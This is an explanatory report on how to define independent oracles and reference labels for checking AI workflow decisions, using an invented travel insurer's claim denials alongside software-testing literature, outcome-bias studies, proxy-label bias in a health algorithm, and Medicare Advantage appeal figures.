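# Checking AI workflow decisions: how to define an independent oracle before relying on them

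## What an oracle is and why a decision needs one

An AI workflow decision is a choice from a fixed set of actions, such as approve, deny or refer, that an AI system makes or largely determines within a work process. An insurer may let such a system approve claims, a shop may let it refuse refunds, and a public office may let it route cases or change records. Anyone who relies on these decisions needs to know how often they are right, and has to learn this from a source other than the system. A check based on the system's own reading of a case would repeat any mistake in that reading.

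An oracle, a term from software testing, is any procedure that gives a verdict on whether a decision was correct. It can be a rule, a check of a record's final state, a panel of experts, a later outcome, or another model. Much of the difficulty in checking AI decisions arises because the oracle can be wrong.

### A travel insurer and its denials

The rest of this report uses the example of a travel insurer that receives 10,000 claims a month. The insurer and its numbers are invented. An AI step reads the claim form, the policy and anything the traveller attached, then approves the claim, denies it or refers it to a human claims handler. It denies 1,000 claims a month.

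One of the 1,000 denials concerns a suitcase worth 400 euros. The AI step denied the claim under the policy's exclusion for unattended baggage, but the traveller had handed the suitcase over at the check-in desk and the airline lost it, which the policy covers. Ground truth means whether a decision was in fact correct under a stated definition of correctness, even if nobody ever finds out. Here the ground truth is that the denial was wrong. If "correct" instead meant "reasonable given the papers on file that day", and the file had held no baggage receipt, the same denial might count as correct.

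Suppose the insurer asks a senior handler to re-read some of the denials with the complete file. The handler's review is the oracle. The handler writes "denial wrong" for the suitcase. This is the reference label, the answer that the oracle records for one case and that the insurer treats as true in the evaluation. If the handler overlooks the baggage receipt and writes "denial correct" instead, that becomes the reference label, and every figure the insurer computes from it will count the suitcase denial as correct.

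So there are two ways for a decision to turn out and two ways for the oracle to mark it:

| | The decision was correct | The decision was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle passes it | True pass: the traveller left a bag alone on a café terrace, and the handler confirms the denial. | False pass: the airline lost the suitcase, but the handler overlooks the receipt and confirms the denial. |
| The oracle fails it | False fail: the policy had run out before the trip, but the handler consults an old copy of the contract and calls the denial wrong. | True fail: the handler finds the baggage receipt and calls the denial wrong. |

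The insurer sees only the rows of this table. Nothing in the handler's label reveals which column a case belongs to.

Each kind of mistake has its own rate, with its own denominator. The false pass rate is the share of wrong decisions that the oracle marks as correct. If 100 of the 1,000 denials are wrong and the handler would confirm 20 of those, the false pass rate is 20 per cent. The false fail rate is the share of correct decisions that the oracle marks as wrong. If the handler would reject 45 of the 900 correct denials, the false fail rate is 5 per cent. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses the older decision theory terms "miss" and "false alarm" for these two mistakes.

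*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey of the field by Barr, Harman and colleagues, expresses the distinction in logic. Write G(a) for "behaviour a is in fact right" and D(a) for "the oracle accepts a". An oracle is sound when D(a) implies G(a), so that it never gives a false pass. It is complete when G(a) implies D(a), so that it never gives a false fail. Barr, Harman and colleagues conclude that an oracle cannot, in general, be both. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A handler who rejects every denial never gives a false pass, and one who confirms every denial never gives a false fail, so an insurer learns very little about its oracle from only one of the two error rates.

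An evaluation plan fixes the decision, the oracle, the sample, the analysis and the thresholds before anyone sees results, so that nobody can choose a threshold to suit them. The insurer's plan might name April's denials as the cases and the senior handler's review as the oracle, and set the share of wrong denials above which the AI step may no longer deny claims alone. In an audit, someone checks decisions against an oracle and states a conclusion for someone who relies on it, perhaps the insurer's board.

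An auditor can report that 8 per cent of the denials in a travel insurer's sample were wrong by the handler's labels, but the board decides whether that error rate is acceptable. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for military systems in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. Testing generates data, evaluation judges the data against stated criteria, and the decision to field a system takes into account that judgment along with need, cost and schedule.

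### Where the idea comes from

Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In 1981 Howden described the oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking test output, in a passage that the tester Michael Bolton reprints on DevelopSense. Howden's examples were tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results, and informal descriptions of the requirements.

A year later, Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky, in *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, listed five things a program test needs. These are the program, a description of its expected behaviour, a way of observing its actual behaviour, a description of the inputs it should handle, and a method for comparing the actual behaviour with the expected. They judged that the description of expected behaviour is often the hardest to obtain. The travel insurer has the AI step, can record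 every decision, knows what claims come in, and can compare two columns of a spreadsheet, but it has no list of the decisions the AI step should have made.

Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* dealt with programs for which nobody can practically supply such a list. Barr and colleagues quote a passage from it in which Weyuker explains that some programs are written to find an answer, and would not be needed if the answer were already known. Claims decisions fit this description only partly. A competent handler could decide any one of the 10,000 claims, but the insurer brought in the AI step to save handlers that work, and checking every decision by hand would bring it all back. The obstacle is mostly cost, though for some claims the facts are also unavailable.

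The work on non-testable programs produced two ideas that still matter. One is Davis and Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program that a different team writes independently, perhaps in another programming language. If the two versions give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, but both may contain the same mistake even if they agree. The other is Weyuker's observation that a tester can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. In Bolton's example, a cosine function returns 4.2, which must be wrong because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Similarly, the insurer can be sure that a payment above the policy's limit is wrong without working out what it owed. Checks like this are dependable and take little effort, but they can't show whether denying the suitcase claim is wrong, because a denial doesn't break any such limit.

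Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on software test oracles from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the oracle comes from. In 317 of them it comes from a formal specification, and in 245 testers derive it from other sources, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Another 76 rely on general knowledge of obvious failures, such as crashes. Only 56 deal with cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge. Barr and colleagues found these publications by keyword search, so the proportions are rough. Still, contested insurance claims belong largely to the last and smallest group, so the insurer can borrow less from software testing than one might expect from the total of 694.

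Bolton objects to the emphasis on correctness. He argues that all oracles are fallible, so no number of passed tests can prove that a program works; a test can only help to show that it does not. He and his colleague James Bach therefore define an oracle as a means by which testers recognise a problem. This definition is enough for an insurer that wants to find and repair bad denials, but it is too weak for one that wants to tell its board what share of the 1,000 denials is wrong. Counting the problems an oracle recognises gives at best a minimum, and only if the oracle raises no false alarms. Because the oracle is fallible, as Bolton says, the insurer needs to know how often it misses bad denials and how often it flags good ones before it can estimate the share. Measuring those error rates requires a correct answer to compare with the oracle's.

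The choice of oracle also affects whether results can be compared. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl complained that empirical research on testing had no widely adopted common foundation, which made its results hard to generalise and compare. Similarly, if two insurers both report 5 per cent wrong denials, the figures are hard to compare if one insurer checked its decisions against a rule about policy dates and the other used a panel of handlers who read whole files.

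### What changes when the thing under test is a decision

A calculator has a specification that everyone accepts, but a claims decision depends on a policy document with phrases like "reasonable care". If a traveller pushed a bag under a café chair and hooked the strap around one ankle, two experienced handlers may read the same file and disagree about whether the bag was left unattended, without either making a mistake. Ordinary software has a similar problem. Barr and colleagues report that most testers in industry also work without formal specifications, and they describe written documentation as often partial and ambiguous. But a programmer can usually ask the customer what the program should do and write down the answer, while the insurer would have to settle what "unattended" means for thousands of situations that nobody pictured when writing the policy. Until someone defines correctness,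 the handler's verdict on the bag is as much an opinion about the policy as a finding about the decision.

Even with a definition, more than one action may be acceptable. If the receipts attached to a claim look altered, denying the claim or referring it to a fraud specialist might be defensible, while approving it would be a mistake. Adrion and colleagues describe an ideal oracle as a source that gives the full expected output for any input. Such an oracle suits this case badly because it would give one action as correct and count the other as wrong. The survey by Barr and colleagues defines an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a behaviour, so it can accept several. The function may also be partial, returning no verdict for some cases. The insurer can therefore use "deny or refer" as the reference label for the altered receipts, and the handler can write "cannot tell" for a claim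 that depends on a conversation nobody recorded. The evaluation plan then has to specify how such cases count, since dropping them would leave only the easy ones.

The AI step also takes actions along with its decisions. Before it denies a claim, it may look up a flight, write a note in the customer's record and send a letter. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 documented testing practices, argue that tests of agentic systems (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools) should judge this whole trajectory rather than a single output. An oracle that checks only the word "deny" would pass a correct denial even if the AI step had attached the note to the wrong customer. Bolton makes the same point about conventional software, using the example of a product that returns the correct result but silently sends the user's password to a thief. Barr and colleagues' formal definition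 of an oracle already covers such cases, because it lets an oracle judge a sequence of inputs and observations, including the state of a database. The insurer still has to decide which parts of the trajectory matter.

A tester normally has a program's output as soon as the run ends. When an insurer denies a traveller's claim, however, the facts that would show the denial to be wrong may arrive months later, with an appeal, or never, because many travellers will give up. The insurer cannot assume that travellers who don't appeal agree with the denial.

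### Logs, confidence scores and reports of success

Companies that run AI systems already have much material that looks like evidence of correct decisions. Most of it does not meet Howden's first requirement for an oracle, that the mechanism be external.

A log records what happened. The insurer's log may show that the AI step opened the suitcase file at 14:02, read three documents and issued a denial at 14:03. An investigator would want those details, but they don't show whether the policy covered the suitcase. A log can become an input to an oracle when someone compares it with an outside standard. For example, a person could write the rule "no denial without opening every attachment" without consulting the AI step. Comparing the log with that rule checks the procedure, and would catch the suitcase denial if the baggage receipt was a fourth document. A log of past decisions also needs checking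 against an outside standard. Testers routinely use the previous version of a program as the oracle for the next one, but Barr and colleagues point out that this assumes the previous version was right. If the insurer's handlers used to deny lost-luggage claims too readily, an AI step that agrees with their old decisions will also deny them too readily.

The AI step's confidence score is not an independent check on its decision, because both come from the same reading of the file. Suppose the step attaches a score of 0.97 to the suitcase denial. Barr and colleagues allow for probabilistic oracles, which return a number between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a fail, and the score has the same form. But if the AI's reading left out the baggage receipt, the score doesn't account for the receipt either. The score may still help handlers choose which denials to review first, if those with low scores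 are wrong more often. To find out, the insurer needs reference labels from another source for denials with both high and low scores. Until it has them, it cannot know whether a score of 0.97 means that 97 in 100 such denials are correct or only 70.

The system's own report of success, such as "claim assessed under section 4, customer informed", makes two claims. Someone can check the outgoing mail to see whether the customer was sent a letter, but the insurer still doesn't know whether section 4 justified the denial, which is what it wanted to find out. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, a 2026 project of the American standards institute, also aims to get beyond "the AI said so". Its researchers build automated probes, which are language models with a strict scoring guide, to compare each factual claim in an AI system's output with documents that people have selected. One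 probe checks whether the source supports the claim, another whether the text captures the source's full message, and a third whether the source is strong enough for the claim. The results and the evidence go into an audit trail.

This improves on self-report because the documents come from outside the system. The research is still early, and the probes test only whether a document supports a statement, which is a narrower question than the insurer's. The AI step may quote the current policy's exclusion for unattended baggage accurately and in full, yet wrongly apply it to a suitcase that was in the airline's custody.

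## Deciding what makes a decision correct

Before the senior handler reviews any denials, the insurer has to write down what the handler is judging and by which standard, such as the policy's wording or the traveller's loss.

### What the specification has to fix

The specification first defines the unit, which is whatever receives one label. Suppose the 1,000 denied claims contain 1,500 refused items, such as a suitcase, a taxi fare or a hotel night, and in 100 of the claims the AI step wrongly refused exactly one item. Then 10 per cent of the denied claims contain an error, but fewer than 7 per cent of the refused items were refused wrongly.

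The unit can also be a single write to a database or a whole conversation. In τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, it is a whole task. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), an agent succeeds only if the database ends in the right state and certain plain-language assertions also hold. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses the airline part with 50 scored cases. The reservations database must exactly match the state that a reference list of actions would have produced, and the agent must have told the customer every fact the case requires. A language model also scores whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but this score has zero weight, so an agent that breaks a rule can still earn full marks if it meets the other two conditions. The researchers kept the formula so that their results would be comparable with the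 original benchmark's. An insurer that used the same formula would be ignoring breaches of procedure, perhaps without realising it.

The list of permitted actions has to include refusal and referral. In some τ²-bench tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request, and a scorer who counted only completed requests would mark a correct refusal as a failure. There also has to be a rule for when referral is correct. If it always counts as correct, an AI step can refer all 10,000 claims without making a mistake, which saves no work. But if referral is never correct, the AI step has to guess when the papers conflict.

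The list should also set limits on authority. Richard and colleagues give the example of a military system that proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other takes away the unit screening the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who sorts actions by type would file both under "reassign a unit" and might test only one. Approving 40 euros for an umbrella and 9,000 euros for a hospital bill are likewise the same type of action with different stakes, so the insurer might let the AI step approve up to 1,000 euros and require it to refer anything larger.

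The handler should judge the decision on the information available when it was made. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, distinguish between what only the decision maker knew, what only the later judge knows, and what both know. They argue that information which arrives after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) likewise advises people who review cases to consider what was known at the time before they give feedback. For the suitcase, this means showing the handler the file as it stood at 14:03, when the AI step issued the denial. But if the AI step could have asked for the baggage receipt and didn't, it partly caused the gap in the file, and judging from that file alone would excuse the omission. The specification should therefore list the documents that the AI step must request, and the handler should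 count a failure to request them as an error.

The last part is the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the chance, judging from the file, that the policy covers a 400-euro claim. Suppose a wrongful denial costs 600 euros (the traveller's 400 plus the trouble of a dispute), a wrongful payment costs 400, and a referral costs 20 in handler time. On average, denying costs 600 × p, approving costs 400 × (1 − p), and referring costs 20, assuming the handler always gets it right. Denial is cheapest only when p is below about 3 per cent, and approval only when p is above 95 per cent. Claims between those values should go to a handler. If a referral cost 100 euros, denial would be cheapest up to about 17 per cent, so the correct action can change while the file stays the same. The figures also depend on whose losses count. If an insurer counted only its own money, a wrongful denial would cost it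 almost nothing, and denying would nearly always count as correct.

The consequences of errors can also reverse a ranking by accuracy. Baron and Hershey describe two medical tests that distinguish between diseases A and B, which are equally common. Test 1 identifies A in 92 per cent of patients who have it and B in 80 per cent, so it is right 86 per cent of the time overall. Test 2 identifies A in 86 per cent and B in 98 per cent, so it is right 92 per cent of the time. But treatment always cures A and cures B only one time in three. Missing a case of A therefore loses three times as many cures on average as missing a case of B, and the two tests lead to the same number of cures.

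### Three definitions of correctness

Under one definition, a decision is correct if it followed the rules. The best argument for this is that the policy is what the insurer sold and the traveller bought. Both could read it before the trip, two travellers in the same position get the same answer, and another reviewer can check the verdict against the same text years later. If a rule is harsh, the insurer can change it for everyone, which is fairer than having a claims system occasionally ignore it. The definition works less well where the policy's wording is open to interpretation. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human labels for policy compliance converged only after the researchers narrowed the criterion to outcomes.

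A decision can also be defined as correct if competent experts would have made it. Experts can consider things that neither the rules nor the recorded outcomes capture. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied a child-abuse hotline, where workers decide which calls warrant a home visit. The workers' prediction tools estimate whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. But many children at risk can get other help and stay with their families, and the workers are supposed to recognise those cases too. De-Arteaga and colleagues found calls that workers treated as high risk but models trained on removals did not. This definition's weakness is that experts often disagree, and when they agree they may share a mistaken belief or a bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data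 alone cannot rule this out.

The remaining definition is that a decision is correct if it led to a good outcome. Organisations have rules and experts to get good outcomes, and looking at outcomes can reveal a bad rule or a mistake shared by a whole profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical models predicted better than human experts, which nobody could have discovered by using the experts' opinions as the standard. But outcomes depend partly on luck, and the outcome an organisation records may differ from the one it cares about.

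The three definitions give different results for the following claim. A traveller claims 700 euros for a stolen camera. The policy pays for theft only if the traveller reported it to the police within 24 hours, and the police report is dated three days after the theft. The covering letter mentions two nights in hospital, but the traveller attached no proof. The AI step denies the claim. Five experienced handlers shown the same file would all refer it, because they usually waive the deadline for people who were in hospital and one telephone call would settle the matter. Four months later, the police arrest a thief who has the camera, and the hospital confirms the stay.

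| Definition | Best action | Verdict on the denial |
|---|---|---|
| It followed the rules | Deny, because the report came too late and the policy has no exception | Correct |
| Competent experts would have made it | Refer, and telephone the hospital | Wrong |
| It led to a good outcome | Approve, because the theft was real | Wrong |

Suppose instead that the police find the camera in the traveller's own flat. The verdicts based on the rules and on the experts stay the same, but the denial is now correct under the outcome definition, even though the AI step did the same thing with the same file.

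For single decisions, the insurer should probably use the rules where the wording settles the matter and expert judgement on the frozen file where it doesn't. Outcomes are more useful for checking both across many similar cases. If most of the travellers who missed the 24-hour deadline turn out to have been robbed, the insurer should review the deadline. The insurer should record its choice in the evaluation plan, along with the thresholds.

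### Why a sound decision can end badly

Baron and Hershey's paper is mostly about how hard people find it to judge a decision separately from its result. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a physician performs a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The decision is equally good whether the man lives or dies, but the students rated it 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, a good outcome added 0.70 points to the rating. When the last eight students were asked whether the outcome should count, seven said it should not, but those seven showed the bias too.

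Perhaps the students suspected that the physician knew more than they did. To address this, Baron and Hershey used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated a man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated him 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated a man who took the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, so even the result of a gamble he had turned down affected his rating.

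Another of the experiments is closer to the insurer's question of whether to let an AI step go on deciding. In it, 111 students said how willing they were to let a classmate make bets for both of them. In one version, red wins, and the classmate draws a card from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black, then switches to an ordinary deck. Drawing red from the unknown deck is a reason to stay with it and drawing black is a reason to leave, so a classmate who switched after losing decided better than one who switched after winning. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate make the next bets and 1 became less willing, while after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. About half of each group did not change.

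These were small samples of students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The gap is larger than in the original, though the designs are hard to compare and the replication used only this one scenario. Most participants thought the outcome should count, with average answers above 4 on a five-point scale, so many of them were applying a standard they openly held. Among the 44 who thought it should not count, ratings still averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

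A handler who knows that a traveller later won an appeal is likely to judge the original denial too harshly. Good intentions don't seem to prevent this, so the insurer should remove appeal letters and records of later payments from the file before the review.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when a judge cannot find out what the decision maker knew. That reason is weaker for an AI step, because the insurer can store the exact file the step received. Outcomes over many similar cases can also correct a probability estimate. If the insurer denies 1,000 claims that each have a 2 per cent chance of being valid, it should expect about 20 of them to be valid, and under the costs given above all 1,000 denials were sound. If 150 turn out to be valid, the 2 per cent estimate was wrong, although no single valid claim proves it.

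### When spending stood in for illness

Even an organisation that is right to judge by outcomes may measure the wrong one. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for what an organisation wants to know. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict each patient's costs for the following year.

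Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The health system automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so patients with the same score were not equally ill. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

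The algorithm looked fine when measured against spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But spending was a flawed measure, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers such as transport, work and distrust, and to the way doctors treat Black patients. An auditor who used later spending as the oracle would have passed the algorithm. The Society of Actuaries had done something similar when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. The society was independent of the manufacturer, but its evaluation used the same proxy.

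To isolate the label's effect, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models the same way but on different labels, excluding race from the inputs. They then examined the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label the model learned to predict | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs from that group |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
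| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but identified somewhat fewer of the most expensive patients. Doctors' discretion had achieved much less. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 26.9 per cent in a simulation that picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the original score.

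The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. It then worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with an index of predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy for need. A patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses as well as lower bills, so the new label may understate need, as the cost label did.

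The insurer would have a similar problem if it used "overturned on appeal" as its label for a wrong denial. Suppose it denies 500 claims from travellers who read the policy's language easily and 500 from travellers who don't, and 50 denials in each group are wrong. If 20 travellers in the first group win on appeal but only 5 in the second, the insurer will record error rates of 4 per cent and 1 per cent and conclude that the AI step treats the less fluent travellers better. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The insurer can ask the same about its label and test the answer by having a handler review some denials that nobody appealed. The test need not be large, since *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients,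 3 per cent of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels in the table.

### Several acceptable decisions, or no verdict

When the reference label is a set of actions, as with the altered receipts, the handler needs a way to decide which actions belong in it. One way is to include every action whose expected cost is within, say, 10 euros of the lowest. With the costs given earlier and a 2 per cent chance that the claim is valid, the expected costs are 12 euros for denying, 20 for referring and 392 for approving, so the set is "deny or refer". At 10 per cent, the expected cost of denying rises to 60 euros, so the set contains only "refer".

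Handlers seldom think in such numbers, and Baron and Hershey's rating scale suggests a simpler method. It has separate grades for a correct decision whose opposite would also be reasonable and for an incorrect decision that is not unreasonable. The insurer could use similar grades if it decides in advance which ones count as errors. The handler should write down the acceptable set before seeing the AI step's decision, and name the clause or fact that supports each action in it. Otherwise the sets will tend to grow until they include whatever the AI step did. The insurer should also report how many cases had more than one acceptable action, because larger sets lower the error rate without improving the decisions.

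A definition might read: "A denial is correct if the policy's wording excludes the claim or, where the wording is open to interpretation, if a competent handler could defend the denial by naming the clause and the facts that support it. Both tests use only the file as it stood at the time of the decision, plus any document the AI step had a duty to request."

Acceptable sets don't catch inconsistent decisions. If two travellers send in the same doubtful receipts and the AI step denies one claim and refers the other, both decisions pass, but the travellers have received unequal treatment. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers have to measure how widely a planning system's plans vary as well as judge each one. In their example, two military staffs give the system the same problem and get different plans, neither of them mistaken. The insurer could run the same file through the AI step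 20 times and record how often it reaches each decision.

The handler should mark a case undecidable only when a verdict depends on a fact that nobody can now obtain, and should name that fact. A case does not qualify because it is difficult, or because two actions are acceptable, since the handler has a verdict in the latter case. If the definition prevents a verdict, the insurer should amend it and relabel the earlier cases that the change affects.

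Whether a case is undecidable also depends on the definition of a correct decision. Suppose the AI step denies a traveller's claim for her surfboard. She wrote in the claim that an employee promised by telephone that the policy covered it, but nobody recorded the call, so the handler can't establish whether the insurer owed her the money. But if the specification requires the AI step to refer any claim that mentions such a promise, the handler can mark the denial as wrong without knowing what the employee said.

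Some cases will remain undecidable, and the insurer can show their effect by reporting a range. If the handler reviews all 1,000 denials and marks 80 as wrong, 880 as correct and 40 as undecidable, then between 8 and 12 per cent were wrong by the handler's labels. Leaving out the 40 would give a single figure of 8.3 per cent, which looks more precise but assumes that the AI step erred no more often in those cases than in the rest.

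## Why the true answer is often missing

Someone could still establish the truth about most denied claims, but the insurer's records either lack it or contain something that only resembles it. Four obstacles explain most of these cases.

### Four obstacles

Often the answer arrives late. A traveller whose claim the AI step denies in April may take weeks to find the baggage receipt and write an appeal. Suppose the insurer eventually overturns 80 of April's 1,000 denials, 10 of them by the end of May and the rest by October. The recorded error rate for April's denials is then 1 per cent at the end of May and 8 per cent in October. If the insurer installs a new version of the AI step in September and compares its first month with April's final figure, the new version will look much better only because its appeals haven't come in. Comparing the share of denials overturned within 60 days for each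 version avoids this, as long as travellers appeal about as quickly as before.

Health insurance has similar delays. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, covers Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run the public health insurance that mainly serves older Americans. Prior authorisation means the insurer must agree to a treatment before the patient has it. In one case, an insurer denied a scan to an 81-year-old with cancer of the womb and took five weeks to reverse the denial.

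Another obstacle, known as selective labels, is that an organisation may see outcomes only for cases that received a certain decision. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives bail, lending and hiring as examples. A court learns whether a defendant commits another crime on bail only if it grants bail, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends. An error rate computed from the known outcomes therefore estimates the error rate only among approved cases, and more records of the same kind only make that estimate more precise.

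Travellers don't appeal against payments they should not have received, so the travel insurer almost never learns of wrong approvals. It learns more about a denial only if the traveller contests it. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy computed only from observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most, for example if the people a court kept in jail would not have reoffended. They point out that the documentation regulators require may leave out these cases.

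The decision can also change the outcome. The inspector general's reviewers describe a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome whose insurer refused to pay for a walker, estimated at $112, because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. A panel of physicians concluded that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. Suppose the insurer had paid and the patient had not fallen in the following year. An auditor who looked only at the outcome might conclude that the patient never needed the walker, when the walker may have prevented a fall. Unlike in the bail example, the outcome here is on record, but it doesn't show what would have happened under the other decision.

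Finally, the "correct decision" column in an old database often records what somebody decided at the time, which may have been wrong, like the handlers' old denials of lost-luggage claims. The inspector general's reviewers found that insurers refused scans because the patient had not had an X-ray first, although Medicare's rules didn't require one. Filling in missing labels from past decisions can introduce the same kind of mistake. As Chen and colleagues describe it, De-Arteaga and colleagues label missing cases as negative where decision-makers consistently reject that type of case, because they assume consistent rejection implies a negative outcome. But reviewers who all wrongly required an X-ray would also reject cases consistently, so this method could turn their mistakes into labels.

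### What appeals can establish

Appeals are the most obvious place for the travel insurer to look for wrong denials. The insurer already collects them, and a person has examined each one. Suppose travellers appeal 100 of the 1,000 denials and the insurer overturns 80. Someone could use the same records to report that 80 per cent of the denials were wrong, or that 8 per cent were.

Assume for now that every appeal reaches the right answer. Then 80 denials were wrong, 20 were correct, and 900 are unknown. Let r be the share of the 900 unappealed denials that were wrong. The share of all denials that were wrong is

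(80 + 900 × r) / 1,000 = 0.08 + 0.9 × r.

The appeals don't narrow r, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The total is 8 per cent if r is 0, meaning every unappealed denial was correct, and 98 per cent if r is 1, meaning every one was wrong. Liu and colleagues trace such worst-case bounds to the economist Charles Manski's work of 1989. In general, if W of N decisions are known to be wrong and U are unknown, the share of wrong decisions lies between W/N and (W + U)/N. This range is U/N wide, here 90 percentage points, and the insurer can narrow it only by learning about more cases or making assumptions about the unknown ones.

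Now suppose a senior handler reviews 200 of the 900 unappealed denials, chosen at random, and finds 26 wrong. That is 13 per cent, so about 117 of the 900 were probably wrong. Adding the 80 from the appeals gives 197 out of 1,000, or 19.7 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this estimate runs from about 16 to 23 per cent.

The improvement comes almost entirely from choosing the 200 at random, which makes them resemble the other 700 apart from chance differences. If the handler had picked them some other way, the insurer would know only that 106 denials were wrong and 700 remained unknown, and the range would still be 10.6 to 80.6 per cent.

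| What the insurer assumes or does about the 900 unappealed denials | Share of all 1,000 denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Assumes nothing | 8% to 98% |
| Assumes they were wrong no more often than the appealed ones | 8% to 80% |
| Assumes they were wrong exactly as often as the appealed ones | 80% |
| Assumes they were all correct | 8% |
| Reviews 200 at random and finds 26 wrong | 19.7%, or about 16% to 23% with sampling error |

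The assumption in the third row is a simple version of what statisticians call "missing at random". Liu and colleagues state it more carefully: among cases with the same recorded attributes, whether an outcome is visible must not depend on the outcome itself. They get a single answer under this condition, but generally only a range without it. The insurer could compare appealed and unappealed denials of the same size, for the same kind of loss and in the same country. But travellers also know whether the airline had the bag when it went missing or they left it on a café terrace. They act on that knowledge, so appealed denials probably include a larger share of wrong ones than unappealed denials do.

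But a traveller may decide not to appeal a wrong denial because the claim is for only 40 euros or the insurer's answer sounds final. So the assumption in the second row is plausible for the denials as a whole, but it could be false for a group that seldom appeals, such as travellers who struggle with the policy's language.

Appeal decisions may also be wrong. The insurer decides its own appeals, so a handler who misreads the exclusion for unattended baggage may uphold a denial that another handler issued because of the same misreading. An overturned denial may also have been correct when the AI step issued it. If 30 of the 80 successful travellers won by sending a document that the AI step had no duty to request, those 30 denials were correct based on what was in the file at the time. The range would then be 5 to 95 per cent, so the minimum of 8 per cent would be too high.

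A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Under the insurer's evaluation plan, the AI step might have to stop denying claims alone if more than 4 per cent of its denials are wrong. The minimum of 5 per cent exceeds that threshold, so the board doesn't need to wait for a review. If the threshold is 15 per cent, the board can't tell from the appeals whether the AI step meets it.

### Medicare Advantage

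The invented appeals figures are close to real ones. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the American health policy research organisation KFF, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and the insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials, or 9.3 per cent of all denials. Nobody appealed the other 88.5 per cent. If every overturned denial counts as wrong and every upheld one as correct, the share of wrong denials lies between 9.3 per cent, if all the unappealed denials were correct, and 97.8 per cent, if they were all wrong.

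KFF notes that a reversal could mean that the insurer should have approved the request at once, or that the first request lacked the necessary documents. So the lower figure depends on what counts as a wrong denial, as it did for the travel insurer.

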